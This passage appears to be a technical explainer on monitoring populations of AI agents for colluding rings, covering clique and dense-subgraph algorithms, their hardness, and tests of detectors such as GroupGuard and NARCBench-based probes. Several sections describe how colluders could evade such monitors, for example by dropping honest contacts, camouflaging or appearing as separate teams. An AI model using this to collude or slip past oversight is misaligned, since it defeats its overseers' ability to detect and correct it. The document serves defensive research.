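| 0.3033 | 30 | *n*^3 | *n*^2.3712 |
| 0.2145 | 21 | *n*^3.5 | *n*^2.7947 |
| 0.1517 | 15 | *n*^4 | *n*^3.2501 |
| 0.1073 | 11 | *n*^4.5 | *n*^3.7205 |
| 0.0759 | 8 | *n*^5 | *n*^4.1989 |

At a billion steps per second, *n*^3 steps for 10,000 agents take 17 minutes and *n*^2.3712 steps take three seconds, ignoring constant factors. The exponent 2.3712 is the value of ω from before October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm lowers it to 2.25, which is again a mainly theoretical improvement.

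All of these methods still need a clique proportional to √*n*, so they don't contradict the planted clique conjecture.

### Evidence for the conjecture

Nobody has proved the planted clique conjecture, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for maximum clique would find planted cliques too. The main evidence is that whole families of algorithms fail when *k* is much smaller than √*n*. Kunisky and Mao list four:

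- Metropolis dynamics, a random search that adds and removes one agent at a time. Mark Jerrum proved in 1992 that it gets stuck.
- Statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data.
- Low-degree polynomials, which include totals over small patterns like the ones above.
- Sum-of-squares relaxations, which replace the search with a series of increasingly accurate convex optimisation problems. The proof for these doesn't quite cover every size below √*n*.

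A web page about *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* adds constant-depth circuits to the list. These results cover most of the standard techniques, but an unfamiliar kind of algorithm could still succeed.

*Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) also shows that most versions of the conjecture are either all true or all false, including those about finding the clique with a small probability and those about finding it almost always. So an efficient algorithm that succeeded only occasionally would still refute all of these versions. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2025) gives a public-key encryption scheme whose security depends on a somewhat stronger version of the conjecture and one further assumption.

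One line of evidence that planted cliques are hard to find has become weaker. Researchers often treated the failure of low-degree polynomials as a sign that every fast algorithm would fail, at least for problems with enough randomness. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a general form of this rule. Accordingly, in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) describe their own low-degree results as conjectural evidence. The 2025 counterexamples concern other problems, so they don't give a faster way to find planted cliques.

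The refutation of ETH in October 2026 doesn't affect the planted clique conjecture, which is about random graphs and never depended on ETH. The new 3SAT algorithms are also far slower than exhaustive search for a planted clique. Brunner and colleagues discuss what could replace SH if it fails too. One case they consider is that every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which would leave the conjecture intact because exhaustive search for a planted clique already takes quasi-polynomial time. The most extreme case they consider, P = NP, would refute the conjecture. Choi and colleagues still treated it as open in October 2026, and nobody seems to have settled it since. But as with FPT ≠ W[1], its long survival is now weaker evidence for it.

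### What the thresholds mean for 10,000 agents

All these thresholds describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. With a trillion agents, exhaustive search is the only method known to work for cliques of 80 to about a million agents. With 10,000 agents, this range is narrow and its boundaries are not sharp.

The lower boundary, 2 · log₂ *n*, is 26.6 for 10,000 agents, but the exact calculation gives chance cliques of at most 21, so a ring of 22 would already stand out. The figures differ because the formula leaves out a term of about −2 · log₂ log₂ *n*, which becomes unimportant only for enormous graphs.

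The upper boundary is about 100 for the simple spectral test, 61 for tree counts and 30 for tree counts with seeds. The results in the last four rows of the table above hold only for large enough *n*. This is why those rows list cliques of 21 agents or fewer, even though no method could reliably detect cliques that small among 10,000 agents.

The proofs also may not apply to graphs of this size. Kunisky and Mao's main theorem covers only patterns with at most log *n* / (5 log log *n*) agents. For *n* = 10,000 this is about 0.8, which rules out even a single edge, and a triangle would require a graph of about 10²⁷ agents. The 1998 proof for the spectral method requires a ring of at least 10√*n* = 1,000 agents, although counting neighbours works from about 700. The methods may work well on smaller graphs, but the monitor would have to test them by planting rings in its own data.

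Exhaustive search also becomes much shorter if it starts from seeds, which are small groups of connected agents. Checking all sets of 22 agents would take about 10⁶⁷ steps. Suppose instead that a ring has 30 members, and a program picks an agent at random, then one of its neighbours, then a common neighbour of both, and so on until it has five. All five are in the ring about once in 6 billion attempts. When they are, their common neighbours include the other 25 members and about 300 honest agents, whose largest chance clique has only about 12 members. If each attempt takes a millisecond, the search takes about 70 days on one processor, or under two hours on a thousand.

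Heuristics can also do better than the theory suggests. The 1998 paper notes that simple, fast algorithms find chance cliques of about log₂ *n* agents in a random graph, half the size of the largest, and that no known polynomial-time algorithm reliably finds cliques larger than this by any fixed percentage. Yet *Revisiting the challenges of max-clique* (2018) concludes that improved versions of greedy local search can find such cliques in graphs of up to 10 billion vertices, and perhaps more.

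It is harder to prove that a dense graph contains no large clique, which a monitor might want to do before clearing a population. Riazanov (2026) shows that for random dense graphs, such proofs must be exponentially long in certain proof systems, including cutting planes, which uses linear inequalities and whole numbers. Even a good search that finds no large clique therefore leaves some doubt.

Most interaction graphs should be much sparser than the ones in the planted clique problem. With *p* = 0.01, a ring of six adds only about five neighbours to each member's usual 100, so counting neighbours won't reveal the ring. But the graph has only about 500,000 edges, 167,000 triangles and 416 four-member cliques that arise by chance. A program can list all its maximal cliques within seconds, and the ring will be the largest.

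### Scores instead of edges

Turning similarity scores into edges loses information, because a pair just below the threshold is treated the same as a pair with nothing in common. Choi and colleagues study what a monitor can do if it keeps the scores. In their basic model, the score of an honest pair has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score of a pair inside the ring has a higher mean, μ.

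The easiest test averages all the scores. The ring adds about μ*k*²/2 to their sum, which has a standard deviation of about *n*/√2, so the test works when μ is above roughly *n*/*k*². Another fast test looks for a single unusually high score, which requires μ to be at least about 1. Scanning every set of *k* agents works when μ is above roughly 1/√*k*, but it takes far too long. These thresholds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

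For a ring of 25 among 10,000 agents, the scan needs a μ of about 0.2 and the fast tests need about 1, or roughly 1.1 and 2.7 with the logarithms included. If the low-degree evidence is reliable here, no polynomial-time test does much better than the two fast ones. Subtle similarity within a small ring would then be detectable in principle but not in practice, at least in very large populations.

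Several rings are easier to detect than one. If there are γ separate rings of the same size, the averaging test needs a μ of only *n*/(γ*k*²). The required μ is 1 for one ring of 100 agents and 0.1 for ten such rings. A high average doesn't identify the colluding agents, though, and a shared model or a popular page could also cause it.

### When colluders change the edges around them

In the planted clique problem, every edge outside the ring is random, so each member of a ring of 700 has about 350 more neighbours than an honest agent. Real colluders can choose their other contacts, and if every member dropped 350 of its contacts with honest agents, counting neighbours would no longer reveal the ring.

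Semirandom models allow for this kind of interference. In one, an adversary sees the random graph with its planted clique and may delete any edges outside the clique. Feige and Krauthgamer showed in 2000 that a polynomial-time method still finds the clique when *k* is at least a constant times √*n*, so the threshold is of the same order as without an adversary. Their method computes the Lovász theta function, which is an upper bound on the size of the largest clique. Deleting edges can't raise this bound, so the adversary can't hide the clique by making the bound looser. The method can also prove that no larger clique exists. However, Kunisky and Mao point out that the known proofs don't give an explicit constant, and that such methods can be slow.

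An adversary that can also add edges is much more powerful, because it can build decoy cliques. Agrimonti, Bressan and D'Orsi (2025) study a model of Uriel Feige's in which the original graph is arbitrary and only the location of the planted clique is random. The clique contains a fixed share *c* of the *n* agents, and every agent in the original graph must be unconnected to at least a fixed share of the others. Their algorithm runs in almost linear time and finds a clique of (*c*/3)^(O(1/*c*)) · *n* agents.

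This guarantee is useful only for huge rings. If the hidden constant is 1, the algorithm finds a clique of at least 278 when half of 10,000 agents collude, but when only a tenth of the agents collude, the guaranteed size stays below one agent until the population exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁴. No one can guarantee as much when the adversary also chooses where the clique goes. Agrimonti and colleagues note that, under the Unique Games Conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a clique containing a fixed share of the agents in that case. Since OpenAI has proved that conjecture, this limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

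The assumption that the clique is placed at random is questionable for AI agents. A colluding group probably forms among agents that already work together or use the same tools. Its members will therefore share many honest contacts, and the densest part of the graph around them may include honest agents too.

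## Looking for dense groups instead of cliques

A clique search can miss a ring because of one missing edge. A monitor can instead look for a group with many edges among its members, even if some pairs have none. Several methods for this run in polynomial time on every graph, so NP-hardness does not limit them. Their main weakness is that they often return nearby honest agents along with the ring.

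### Edges per agent

A group's density is usually measured as the number of edges inside it divided by the number of agents in it. The share of pairs that have an edge is less useful because any two neighbours already reach the maximum of 100%, as Lanciano, Miyauchi and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on the Densest Subgraph Problem and its Variants*. A clique of *k* agents has (*k* − 1)/2 edges per agent, so larger cliques score higher. The densest subgraph is the group with the most edges per agent.

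Suppose the monitor fails to record the edge AC in the example graph with agents A to H:

| Group | Edges | Edges per agent |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD (the ring) | 5 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| ABCDE | 6 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| ABCDEF | 8 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| ABCDEFG | 9 | 9/7 = 1.29 |
| All eight agents | 10 | 10/8 = 1.25 |

The densest subgraph is ABCDEF, which merges the ring with the honest team. Adding E and F to the ring brings three new edges for two agents, or 1.5 edges per agent, which raises the average above the ring's 1.25. Even if the monitor had recorded AC, the ring would only tie with ABCDEF, at 1.5.

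### Peeling

The fastest methods, including the *k*-core search described earlier, repeatedly remove the agents with the fewest neighbours. The *k*-core search never deletes a ring whose members each have at least *k* neighbours in the ring, so it tolerates missing edges, but it also keeps every honest group that meets the same condition.

In 2000 Moses Charikar analysed a version that doesn't need a value of *k*. The program removes an agent with the fewest remaining neighbours, records the number of edges per agent among those left, and repeats until no agents remain. It then returns the group with the most edges per agent. In the example without AC, it removes H and then G, which raises the number of edges per agent from 1.25 to 1.29 and then 1.33. Removing A lowers it to 1.2, and it stays below 1.33 after that, so the program returns ABCDEF.

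This greedy peeling always finds a group with at least half as many edges per agent as the densest subgraph. Let S be the densest subgraph, with λ edges per agent. The proof has three steps:

1. Every member of S has at least λ neighbours in S. Otherwise, removing that member would take away fewer than λ edges, and the rest of S would have more than λ edges per agent.
2. Consider the moment just before the program first removes a member of S. All of S is still there, so this agent has at least λ neighbours. The program always removes an agent with the fewest, so every remaining agent has at least λ neighbours.
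3. Adding up everyone's neighbours counts each edge twice, so at this moment there are at least λ/2 edges per agent. The program's answer is at least as good, because it returns the best group it saw.

A similar argument shows that the *k*-core with the largest possible *k* is also within a factor of 2. *An Efficient and Exact Algorithm for Locally h-Clique Densest Subgraph Discovery* (2024) credits this result to Fang and colleagues.

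Greedy peeling can come close to this worst case. Suppose ten coordinators each deal with the same 1,000 workers, while 120,000 honest agents work in teams of 12, each of which forms a clique. The group of coordinators and workers has 9.9 edges per agent, compared with 5.5 for each team. But a worker has ten neighbours and a team member has 11, so the program removes the workers first. The densest group it finds is the whole population, with about 5.5 edges per agent.

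The coordinators and workers could well be a colluding ring, and a clique search would miss them too, because no three of them are all connected to one another. An exact search for the densest subgraph would find them. Greedy peeling usually does better on real graphs. On the datasets tested in *Flowless* (2019), it always found a group with at least 80% as many edges per agent as the densest subgraph.

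### Exact answers from minimum cuts

In 1984 Andrew Goldberg published an exact algorithm that guesses a number β and checks whether any group has more than β edges per agent. Lanciano and colleagues describe a slightly simplified version. The program builds a network with one node for each agent, plus a source and a sink, and these links:

- from the source to each agent, with a capacity of half the agent's number of neighbours
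- from each agent to the sink, with capacity β
- between every two neighbouring agents, in both directions, with capacity 1/2.

A cut puts some agents on the source's side and the rest on the sink's side. Its cost is the total capacity of the links that lead from the source's side to the sink's side. If S is the set of agents on the source's side, the cost is

*m* + β|S| − *e*(S)

where *m* is the number of edges in the whole graph, |S| is the number of agents in S and *e*(S) is the number of edges inside S. Each agent in S adds β. Each edge adds 1 unless both its ends are in S. If neither end is in S, the source's links to the two ends contribute 1/2 each. If one end is in S, the source's link to the other end contributes 1/2 and the link between the two agents contributes another 1/2.

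If S is empty, the cut has capacity *m*. A cut with smaller capacity therefore exists exactly when some group has more than β edges per agent. Standard maximum-flow algorithms find the minimum cut in polynomial time.

In the example without AC, *m* is 10. For β = 1.25, the group ABCDEF has a cost of 10 + 7.5 − 8 = 9.5, so some group has more than 1.25 edges per agent. For β = 1.34, its cost is 10.04 and no other group has a cost below 10, so no group has more than 1.34. Each guess halves the range of possible values. If two groups have different numbers of edges per agent, those numbers differ by at least 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)), so the program can stop once the range is smaller than that. With 10,000 agents and 500,000 edges, this takes about 45 guesses.

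A faster variant combines all the guesses into one computation that takes on the order of *m* · *n* · log *n* steps, or about a minute for this graph at a billion steps per second. Charikar also found an exact method based on linear programming, but *In Search of Dense Subgraphs* (2019) describes it as typically slower than Goldberg's.

For larger graphs, *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (Grigorescu and Taziki, 2026) gives the first algorithm that gets within any fixed percentage of the optimum in time proportional to the size of the graph. They trace the factor of 2 in greedy peeling to counting each edge fully for both of its ends. Their algorithm instead divides each edge between its ends and shifts the shares to even out the agents' totals. In the densest subgraph, some division gives every member exactly λ, the subgraph's number of edges per agent.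 Agents whose totals stay low are mostly outside the densest subgraph, so the algorithm can discard them and continue with a smaller graph.

### Spectral partitioning

A program can also cut the graph into parts with few edges between them. Cutting off a single agent often crosses few edges too, so the program needs a measure that favours balanced cuts. One such measure is uniform sparsity, which *Integrality Gap Bounds for the Goemans-Linial SDP on Finite Abelian Cayley Graphs* (2026) defines as the probability that a random edge crosses the cut, divided by the probability that two random agents are on opposite sides.

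Finding the best cut by this measure is NP-hard, so spectral partitioning solves an easier problem first. It gives each agent *u* a number *x*ᵤ, and keeps neighbours' numbers similar by minimising the sum of (*x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ)² over all edges *uv*. The numbers must add up to 0 and their squares must add up to 1. The solution is an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix. The program then sorts the agents by their numbers and tries every place to cut the list in two.

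In the example without AC, the numbers are as follows, scaled so that H gets 1:

| A, B, C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.44 | −0.29 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1 |

The best cut falls between F and G. One of the ten edges crosses it, and two random agents are on opposite sides with probability 0.375, so its sparsity is 0.27. A cut between D and E would isolate the ring, but its sparsity is higher, at 0.4. The first cut therefore leaves the ring and the honest team together, as the densest subgraph did. If the program then cuts ABCDEF in two, it gets ABCD, which is the ring, and EF, which is the honest team without D.

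Cheeger's inequality gives a guarantee for a version of the method that weights agents by their number of neighbours. If the edges crossing some cut make up a share φ of the edge ends on its smaller side, the method finds a cut with a share of at most 2√φ, which is 0.2 for φ = 0.01. A slower method based on semidefinite programming finds a cut whose uniform sparsity is within a factor of order √log *n* of the best.

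Neither guarantee helps find a ring whose members also have many honest contacts. If each of 20 colluders has 100 honest neighbours, the ring has at most 190 edges inside it and 2,000 leading out. A program that looks for cuts with few crossing edges is therefore unlikely to separate it.

### Why small rings disappear in busy graphs

The densest subgraph can include far more than one honest team. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents in which every pair has a 1% chance of an edge, the whole population has about 50 edges per agent, while a ring of 20 that forms a clique has only 9.5. The densest subgraph therefore contains almost every agent, and finding it exactly does not help the monitor identify the ring.

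In general, a ring counts as denser than the whole population only if it has more members than the average agent has neighbours, about 100 here. A clique search can still find a ring of six in the same graph, because a clique that large rarely arises by chance. The two methods solve different problems, since a densest-subgraph search favours large groups and a clique search looks for groups with no missing edges.

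Lowering the required number of edges per agent doesn't solve this. *A Phase Transition for Small Dense Subhypergraphs* (Kuang and Wang, 2026) reviews a theorem by Janzer, Sudakov and Tomon that any graph with enough edges contains small, fairly dense groups, however its edges are arranged. In the random graph above, about 670 groups of eight agents have 16 edges by chance, or two per agent. A clique of five also has two edges per agent but rarely appears by chance, and a group of eight with 24 of its 28 possible edges almost never does. A monitor can therefore allow for a few missing edges, but it should judge a small group by how many edges are missing rather than by its edges per agent.

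### Fixing the size of the group

The monitor could instead look for the *k* agents with the most edges between them. For *k* = 4, this gives the right answer in the example, since ABCD has five edges and no other group of four agents has more than four edges. But this problem, called densest *k*-subgraph, is NP-hard. If the best group has all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible edges, it is a clique of size *k*, so solving this problem would also solve the clique problem.

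Finding the densest group of at most *k* agents is also NP-hard, and so is finding the densest group of at least *k*. When the group must have at least *k* agents, a fast algorithm can find one at least half as dense as the densest, but this doesn't help with small rings because the algorithm may still return most of the population.

*Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) gives the best known guarantee for groups of exactly *k* agents. In a graph of *n* agents, for any ε above 0, its algorithm finds *k* agents with at least 1/*n*^(1/4+ε) as many edges as the densest group of that size, up to a constant factor, in *n*^(O(1/ε)) time. For 10,000 agents, *n*^(1/4) is 10. If 20 colluding agents form a clique, they have 190 edges between them, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to find 20 agents with about 19. Any 20 agents connected in a tree have that many,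 so the guarantee is no help in detecting this clique.

The idea behind the algorithm is more useful. Bhaskara and colleagues define the log-density of a graph as the power to which the number of agents must be raised to give the average number of neighbours. With 10,000 agents and 100 neighbours each, the log-density is 1/2. They show that counting small trees with fixed end points can detect a group whose log-density is higher than that of the surrounding random graph. For a log-density of 1/2, this means counting the common neighbours of two agents.

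In the random graph with 10,000 agents, two honest agents have one common neighbour on average, and probably no pair has 12 or more. Suppose a ring of 20 is missing a fifth of its edges. Two members then have about 18 × 0.8² = 11.5 common neighbours inside the ring and one outside it, so more than half the ring's pairs have at least 12. A program can count the common neighbours of every pair in about 50 million steps, which takes well under a second. This method works despite missing edges and finds a ring that the densest subgraph misses. But two honest members of a busy team can also have dozens of common neighbours, so the monitor has to compare the counts with a null model that includes teams.

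Weaker groups are harder to find. Bhaskara and colleagues describe a case their methods can't handle, in which a random graph of *n* agents contains a group of √*n* whose members each have slightly fewer than *n*^(1/4) neighbours within the group. With 10,000 agents, this is a group of 100 whose members each have almost ten neighbours inside it, compared with the one expected by chance.

### How hard the fixed-size problem is

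Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026) point out in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* that nobody has proved it NP-hard to approximate densest *k*-subgraph even within a factor of 1.001. The evidence for hardness relies on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. For example, if the planted clique conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the problem within any constant factor.

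*Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) ruled out much larger approximation factors. The original proof assumed ETH, which OpenAI later refuted. Within days of the refutation, Manurangsi restated the result under a weaker hypothesis, Almost-ETH. Brunner and colleagues then proved Almost-ETH equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, so it is still open.

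The reduction is similar to the ones for clique. Each vertex is a setting of some fixed number of a formula's variables. Two vertices share an edge if their settings agree on any variables they share and together violate no clause. If the formula has a solution, the settings that match it form a clique of some size *k*. If every full setting violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses, any *k* vertices have very few edges between them, because most pairs among them contradict each other or violate a clause.

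Under Almost-ETH, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a graph that contains a clique of size *k* from one in which every group of *k* agents has at most a 1/2^((log *n*)^(1−ε)) share of its possible edges, for any constant ε above 0. The factor 2^((log *n*)^(1−ε)) grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, so a wide gap remains between it and the *n*^(1/4) factor of the best known algorithm. The result also doesn't limit what algorithms can do on small populations. For ε = 1/2, the factor is smaller than *n*^(1/4) only when there are more than 65,536 agents.

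If the ring does form a clique, an algorithm by Feige and Seltser finds *k* agents with nearly all possible edges between them in *n*^(O(log *n*)) time. In the worst case, this is much faster than any known algorithm for finding the clique itself. But for 10,000 agents, even *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10⁵³ steps.

### The Small Set Expansion Hypothesis

Some hardness results for dense groups rely on the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, which Raghavendra and Steurer proposed in 2010. They conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph containing a small group with few edges to the outside from a graph in which every group of that size has nearly all its edges to the outside. A small group here is a fixed share of the vertices, such as 1%.

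If the hypothesis is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant factor for densest *k*-subgraph, and none improves on the factor of 2 for groups of at least *k* agents.

The small-set expansion hypothesis still seems to be open. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't settle it, because the hypothesis implies a stronger version of that conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the company's October results, includes a hardness result for uniform sparsest cut, but none of its titles mentions small-set expansion. Two papers from November 2026 still assume the hypothesis. In *Two (2 + ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to show that their algorithms are close to the best possible. In *Flows in High Degree Places*, Hershkowitz and Huang (2026) call it "a standard complexity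 assumption".

### FRAUDAR and popular objects

In 2016, Bryan Hooi and colleagues published FRAUDAR, a method for detecting fraud such as fake reviews and bought followers. It looks for dense groups in a bipartite graph of accounts and objects, such as products or web pages, so it avoids the cliques that projection creates. The front page of the German wiki would add only 342 edges to such a graph, one for each visitor.

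FRAUDAR also gives less weight to links to popular objects. A link to an object with *d* links has weight 1/ln(*d* + 5). A group's score is the total weight of the links inside it, divided by the number of accounts and objects in it. The program then uses greedy peeling, repeatedly removing the account or object that contributes the least weight. The proof for unweighted graphs still holds, so the group it returns has at least half the highest possible score. The running time is on the order of *m* · log *n*.

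For example, the wiki's front page and its 342 visitors have a score of 0.17. Eight agents that visited the same eight private pages, which nobody else used, have 64 edges with a weight of 0.39 each. Dividing the total weight by the 16 agents and pages gives a score of 1.56, about nine times as high.

Fraudsters often try to look normal by also linking to popular objects. This camouflage doesn't lower the ring's score, because the score counts only edges inside the group, and an edge's weight depends only on the object's popularity. The ring could lower its score by attracting many honest visitors to its private pages, but those visitors might notice what the pages contain.

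Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on a graph of Twitter followers with 1.47 billion edges. It found a dense group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. This is strong evidence that the method can find large-scale fraud, but a ring of 20 members who interact only on a popular page would still have a low score.

### Comparing the methods

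The table compares these methods with listing all maximal cliques.

| Method | Guarantee | Running time | Missing edges | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing maximal cliques | Finds every clique | Exponential in the worst case, often minutes or less on sparse graphs | One missing edge splits a clique | Lists each group separately |
| *k*-core | Keeps every group whose members each have *k* neighbours in it | Proportional to *n* + *m* | Tolerates them if *k* is low enough | Often merges them |
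| Greedy peeling | At least half the most edges per agent | Proportional to *n* + *m* | Tolerates them | Often merges them |
| Minimum cuts | The most edges per agent | About *m* · *n* · log *n* | Tolerates them | Often merges them |
| Spectral partitioning | At most 2√φ when the best cut has φ | Polynomial, usually fast on sparse graphs | Tolerates them | Puts each agent in one part |
| Densest *k*-subgraph | Within a factor of about *n*^(1/4) | Polynomial, but with a large exponent for the best factor | Tolerates them | Can separate them if *k* is right, but the guarantee is weak |
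| FRAUDAR | At least half the highest score | About *m* · log *n* | Tolerates them | Often merges them |

A monitor can use a fast method to narrow the search and a stricter one to separate the groups. In the example without AC, greedy peeling returns ABCDEF. The monitor can then search those six agents for a near-clique, such as a 2-plex of at least four agents, and the only one is ABCD. This works well when most of the graph is sparse. In a busy graph, where peeling returns nearly everyone, the monitor has to start with the near-clique search or with counts of common neighbours.

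## What tests of collusion detectors have found

Researchers have proved that some dense-subgraph algorithms find a group nearly as dense as the densest one in the graph. But they can only learn how often such a group is a colluding ring by testing the algorithm on cases where the colluders are known. For years before they had AI agents to test, they tried group detection on people, including the bought followers that FRAUDAR found.

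### Earlier tests on people

Wang, Zhou and Guan (2011), in *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets Based on Trading Behaviors*, looked for traders who placed similar orders at about the same time. They used 1,893,519 orders from 66,861 traders in copper, fuel oil and rubber on the Shanghai Futures Exchange, covering nine trading days in September 2008. The method has four steps:

1. For each trader and day, the program adds up the orders in short windows, such as a minute, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. It drops traders with few active windows.
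2. It computes the correlation between every two traders' series and draws an edge if the correlation is above a threshold.
3. It counts the days on which each edge appears and removes the edges that appear on too few.
4. It reports each connected component that remains, which is a set of traders in which a path of edges links any two.

In one illustration, the first trader's net orders over five time windows are 2, −3, 4, −3 and 0, and the second's are 3, −2, 7, 0 and 2. The two series have a correlation of 0.96, so the program would draw an edge between the traders at almost any threshold.

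A connected component is much looser than the clique in the paper's title. The example graph with agents A to H is a single component, although its largest clique has four members. One false edge can merge two unrelated groups into one component.

The exchange piloted a tool based on the method. But the order records don't show which traders were colluding, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them. The method also assumes that ordinary traders' orders are rarely correlated, but the nine days began on 16 September, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, when many unrelated traders were probably reacting to the same news.

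Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) lacked known colluders to test on, so in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* they planted rings in data they took to be honest. At many computer science conferences, authors also serve as reviewers and bid on the papers they would like to review. Members of a ring bid on each other's papers, hoping to review them favourably. Under the study's assignment rule, a bid doubles the reviewer's match score for that paper.

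The study used two datasets, one with real bids from 596 reviewers on 526 papers and one with synthetic bids from 2,483 reviewers on 2,446 papers. It varied the size of the collusion ring and the share of each other's papers that members bid on, then ran several dense-subgraph methods, including FRAUDAR.

The detection methods did badly even against blatant collusion. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best method had an average Jaccard similarity of only 31% with the actual ring. Jaccard similarity is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. A detector that flagged all ten colluders and 22 honest reviewers would score 31%.

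The bids probably contained enough information to detect more rings. Every method missed some rings that were larger than any honest group with a similar density of bids, so an exhaustive search for the largest group of that density might have found them. Colluders could escape every detector and still get themselves assigned to 30% of their ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Ten reviewers using their real names create far fewer edges in the graph than the thousands of Twitter accounts that FRAUDAR found. Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other data, such as how closely each paper matches the reviewer's past work.

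### Graphs of AI agents

Of the detectors tested on AI agents, GroupGuard (Tao et al., March 2026) comes closest to a clique search. In most of its tests, five agents answer a question together, and two of them try to lead the others to a wrong answer. These attackers may endorse each other to fake a consensus, gang up on one honest agent, or reject everything the others propose.

GroupGuard uses clique percolation, a 2005 method by Palla and colleagues, to find tight groups in the graph of support edges described earlier. The method finds all cliques of a chosen size, such as three, and merges any two that share all but one member. In the example graph, the triangles ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD merge into ABCD. DEF stays separate because it shares only D with them. If the edge AC is missing, ABD and BCD still merge, so the method recovers the whole ring, whereas a search for maximal cliques would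 split it.

To detect a fake consensus, GroupGuard then scores each group on how strongly its members support one another and how strongly they challenge outsiders, weighting the two equally. Suspicious agents must also answer multiple-choice questions about situations such as being criticized by a colleague, where one option is to thank the colleague and another is to gather allies and rebut the criticism together. If an agent's answers indicate that it is colluding, GroupGuard cuts its outgoing connections.

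Against a fake consensus, monitoring only the graph was 63.4% accurate, and adding the questions raised accuracy to 83.2%. If accuracy is measured per agent, a program that labeled every agent honest would score 60%, since three of the five are honest. Most of the useful detection therefore seems to come from the questions.

False alarms were common too. On one set of maths problems, GroupGuard flagged 89.7% of the attackers who faked a consensus, and 80.2% of the agents it flagged were attackers. Two in every five agents were attackers, so it flagged about 15% of the honest ones. If only one agent in 100 colluded and these rates stayed the same, about 94% of the flagged agents would be honest.

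These tests also provide little evidence about larger rings, because they used rings of two agents, which have only one edge. Accuracy was between 83% and 89% in groups of 10 and 20 agents, but those figures are for the whole system, including the questions.

In May 2026, Berg and colleagues used only their mutual-information graph, dividing it with a form of spectral partitioning. This method always cuts the graph in two, so to recognise meaningless cuts they compared the average mutual information within the two parts with the average between them.

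Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, with 0.5 bits of mutual information between each pair in the same group and 0.1 bits between each pair in different groups. The ratio of these two values is 5, and only 21% of the total mutual information is between agents in different groups. If every pair had 0.3 bits, the ratio would be 1, and 57% of the total would be between groups for any even split. The program can divide each group again and stop when the ratio gets too low or the split is unstable.

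The main experiment used twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, with each group made up of two pairs. The networks earned rewards for making the same choice as their group and a bonus for matching their partner. The method recovered both the groups and the pairs, and in a further test it tracked agents that switched groups. But three equal groups are an easy case for a method that favours balanced cuts. A ring of five among hundreds of agents would be much harder to find. The networks also weren't colluding, since they were doing what their designers rewarded.

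Berg and colleagues also tried the method on a single language model that read descriptions of teams. They used positions in the text in place of separate agents. When the stated team labels conflicted with the interactions described, the model's hidden states mostly matched the labels. Colluders whose prompts assigned them to different teams might therefore look unconnected.

### Testing every possible group

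*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, an Oxford-led paper from April 2026, later revised, uses a probe instead of a graph. The probe is a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activations, that scores each agent by its resemblance to a colluder. The detector then has to determine whether some unknown group of agents has unusually high scores.

Collusion takes at least two agents, so a population of *n* agents has 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 candidate groups, which is every subset except the empty one and the *n* single agents. That is 11 groups for four agents, about a million for 20, and a number with 362 digits for 1,200.

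A standard way to test many candidates together is the generalised likelihood-ratio test. For each group, it compares how well the scores fit the assumption that this group colludes with how well they fit the assumption that nobody does, and it keeps the largest ratio. Suppose all scores vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, but colluders have a higher average. For a group of *k* agents, the logarithm of the ratio is

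(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*) · (average inside − average outside)² / (2σ²)

For a given *k*, the best group consists of the *k* highest scorers, because swapping a member for a higher-scoring outsider raises the average inside the group and lowers the average outside. The program therefore only has to sort the agents, which takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps.

For example, suppose four agents have scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1, and σ = 1. The top two average 1.9 and the others 0.1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 1.8²/2 = 1.62, so the scores are about five times as likely if the top two collude as if nobody does. No other pair gives a higher ratio.

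This shortcut avoids NP-hardness only because the test scores each agent separately and ignores the relations between agents. In an interaction graph, the evidence is in how pairs of agents interact, so two agents that look ordinary separately can be suspicious together. Sorting agents by individual score can't find such a group, and the search becomes a problem like densest *k*-subgraph.

The paper tests this statistic and four others on a benchmark called NARCBench, in which two of four agents are told to collude. The probes were trained on 50 committee scenarios, then tested on 72 runs of other tasks, such as reviewing code or framing news, and on 40 runs of the blackjack game described earlier. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect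 separation.

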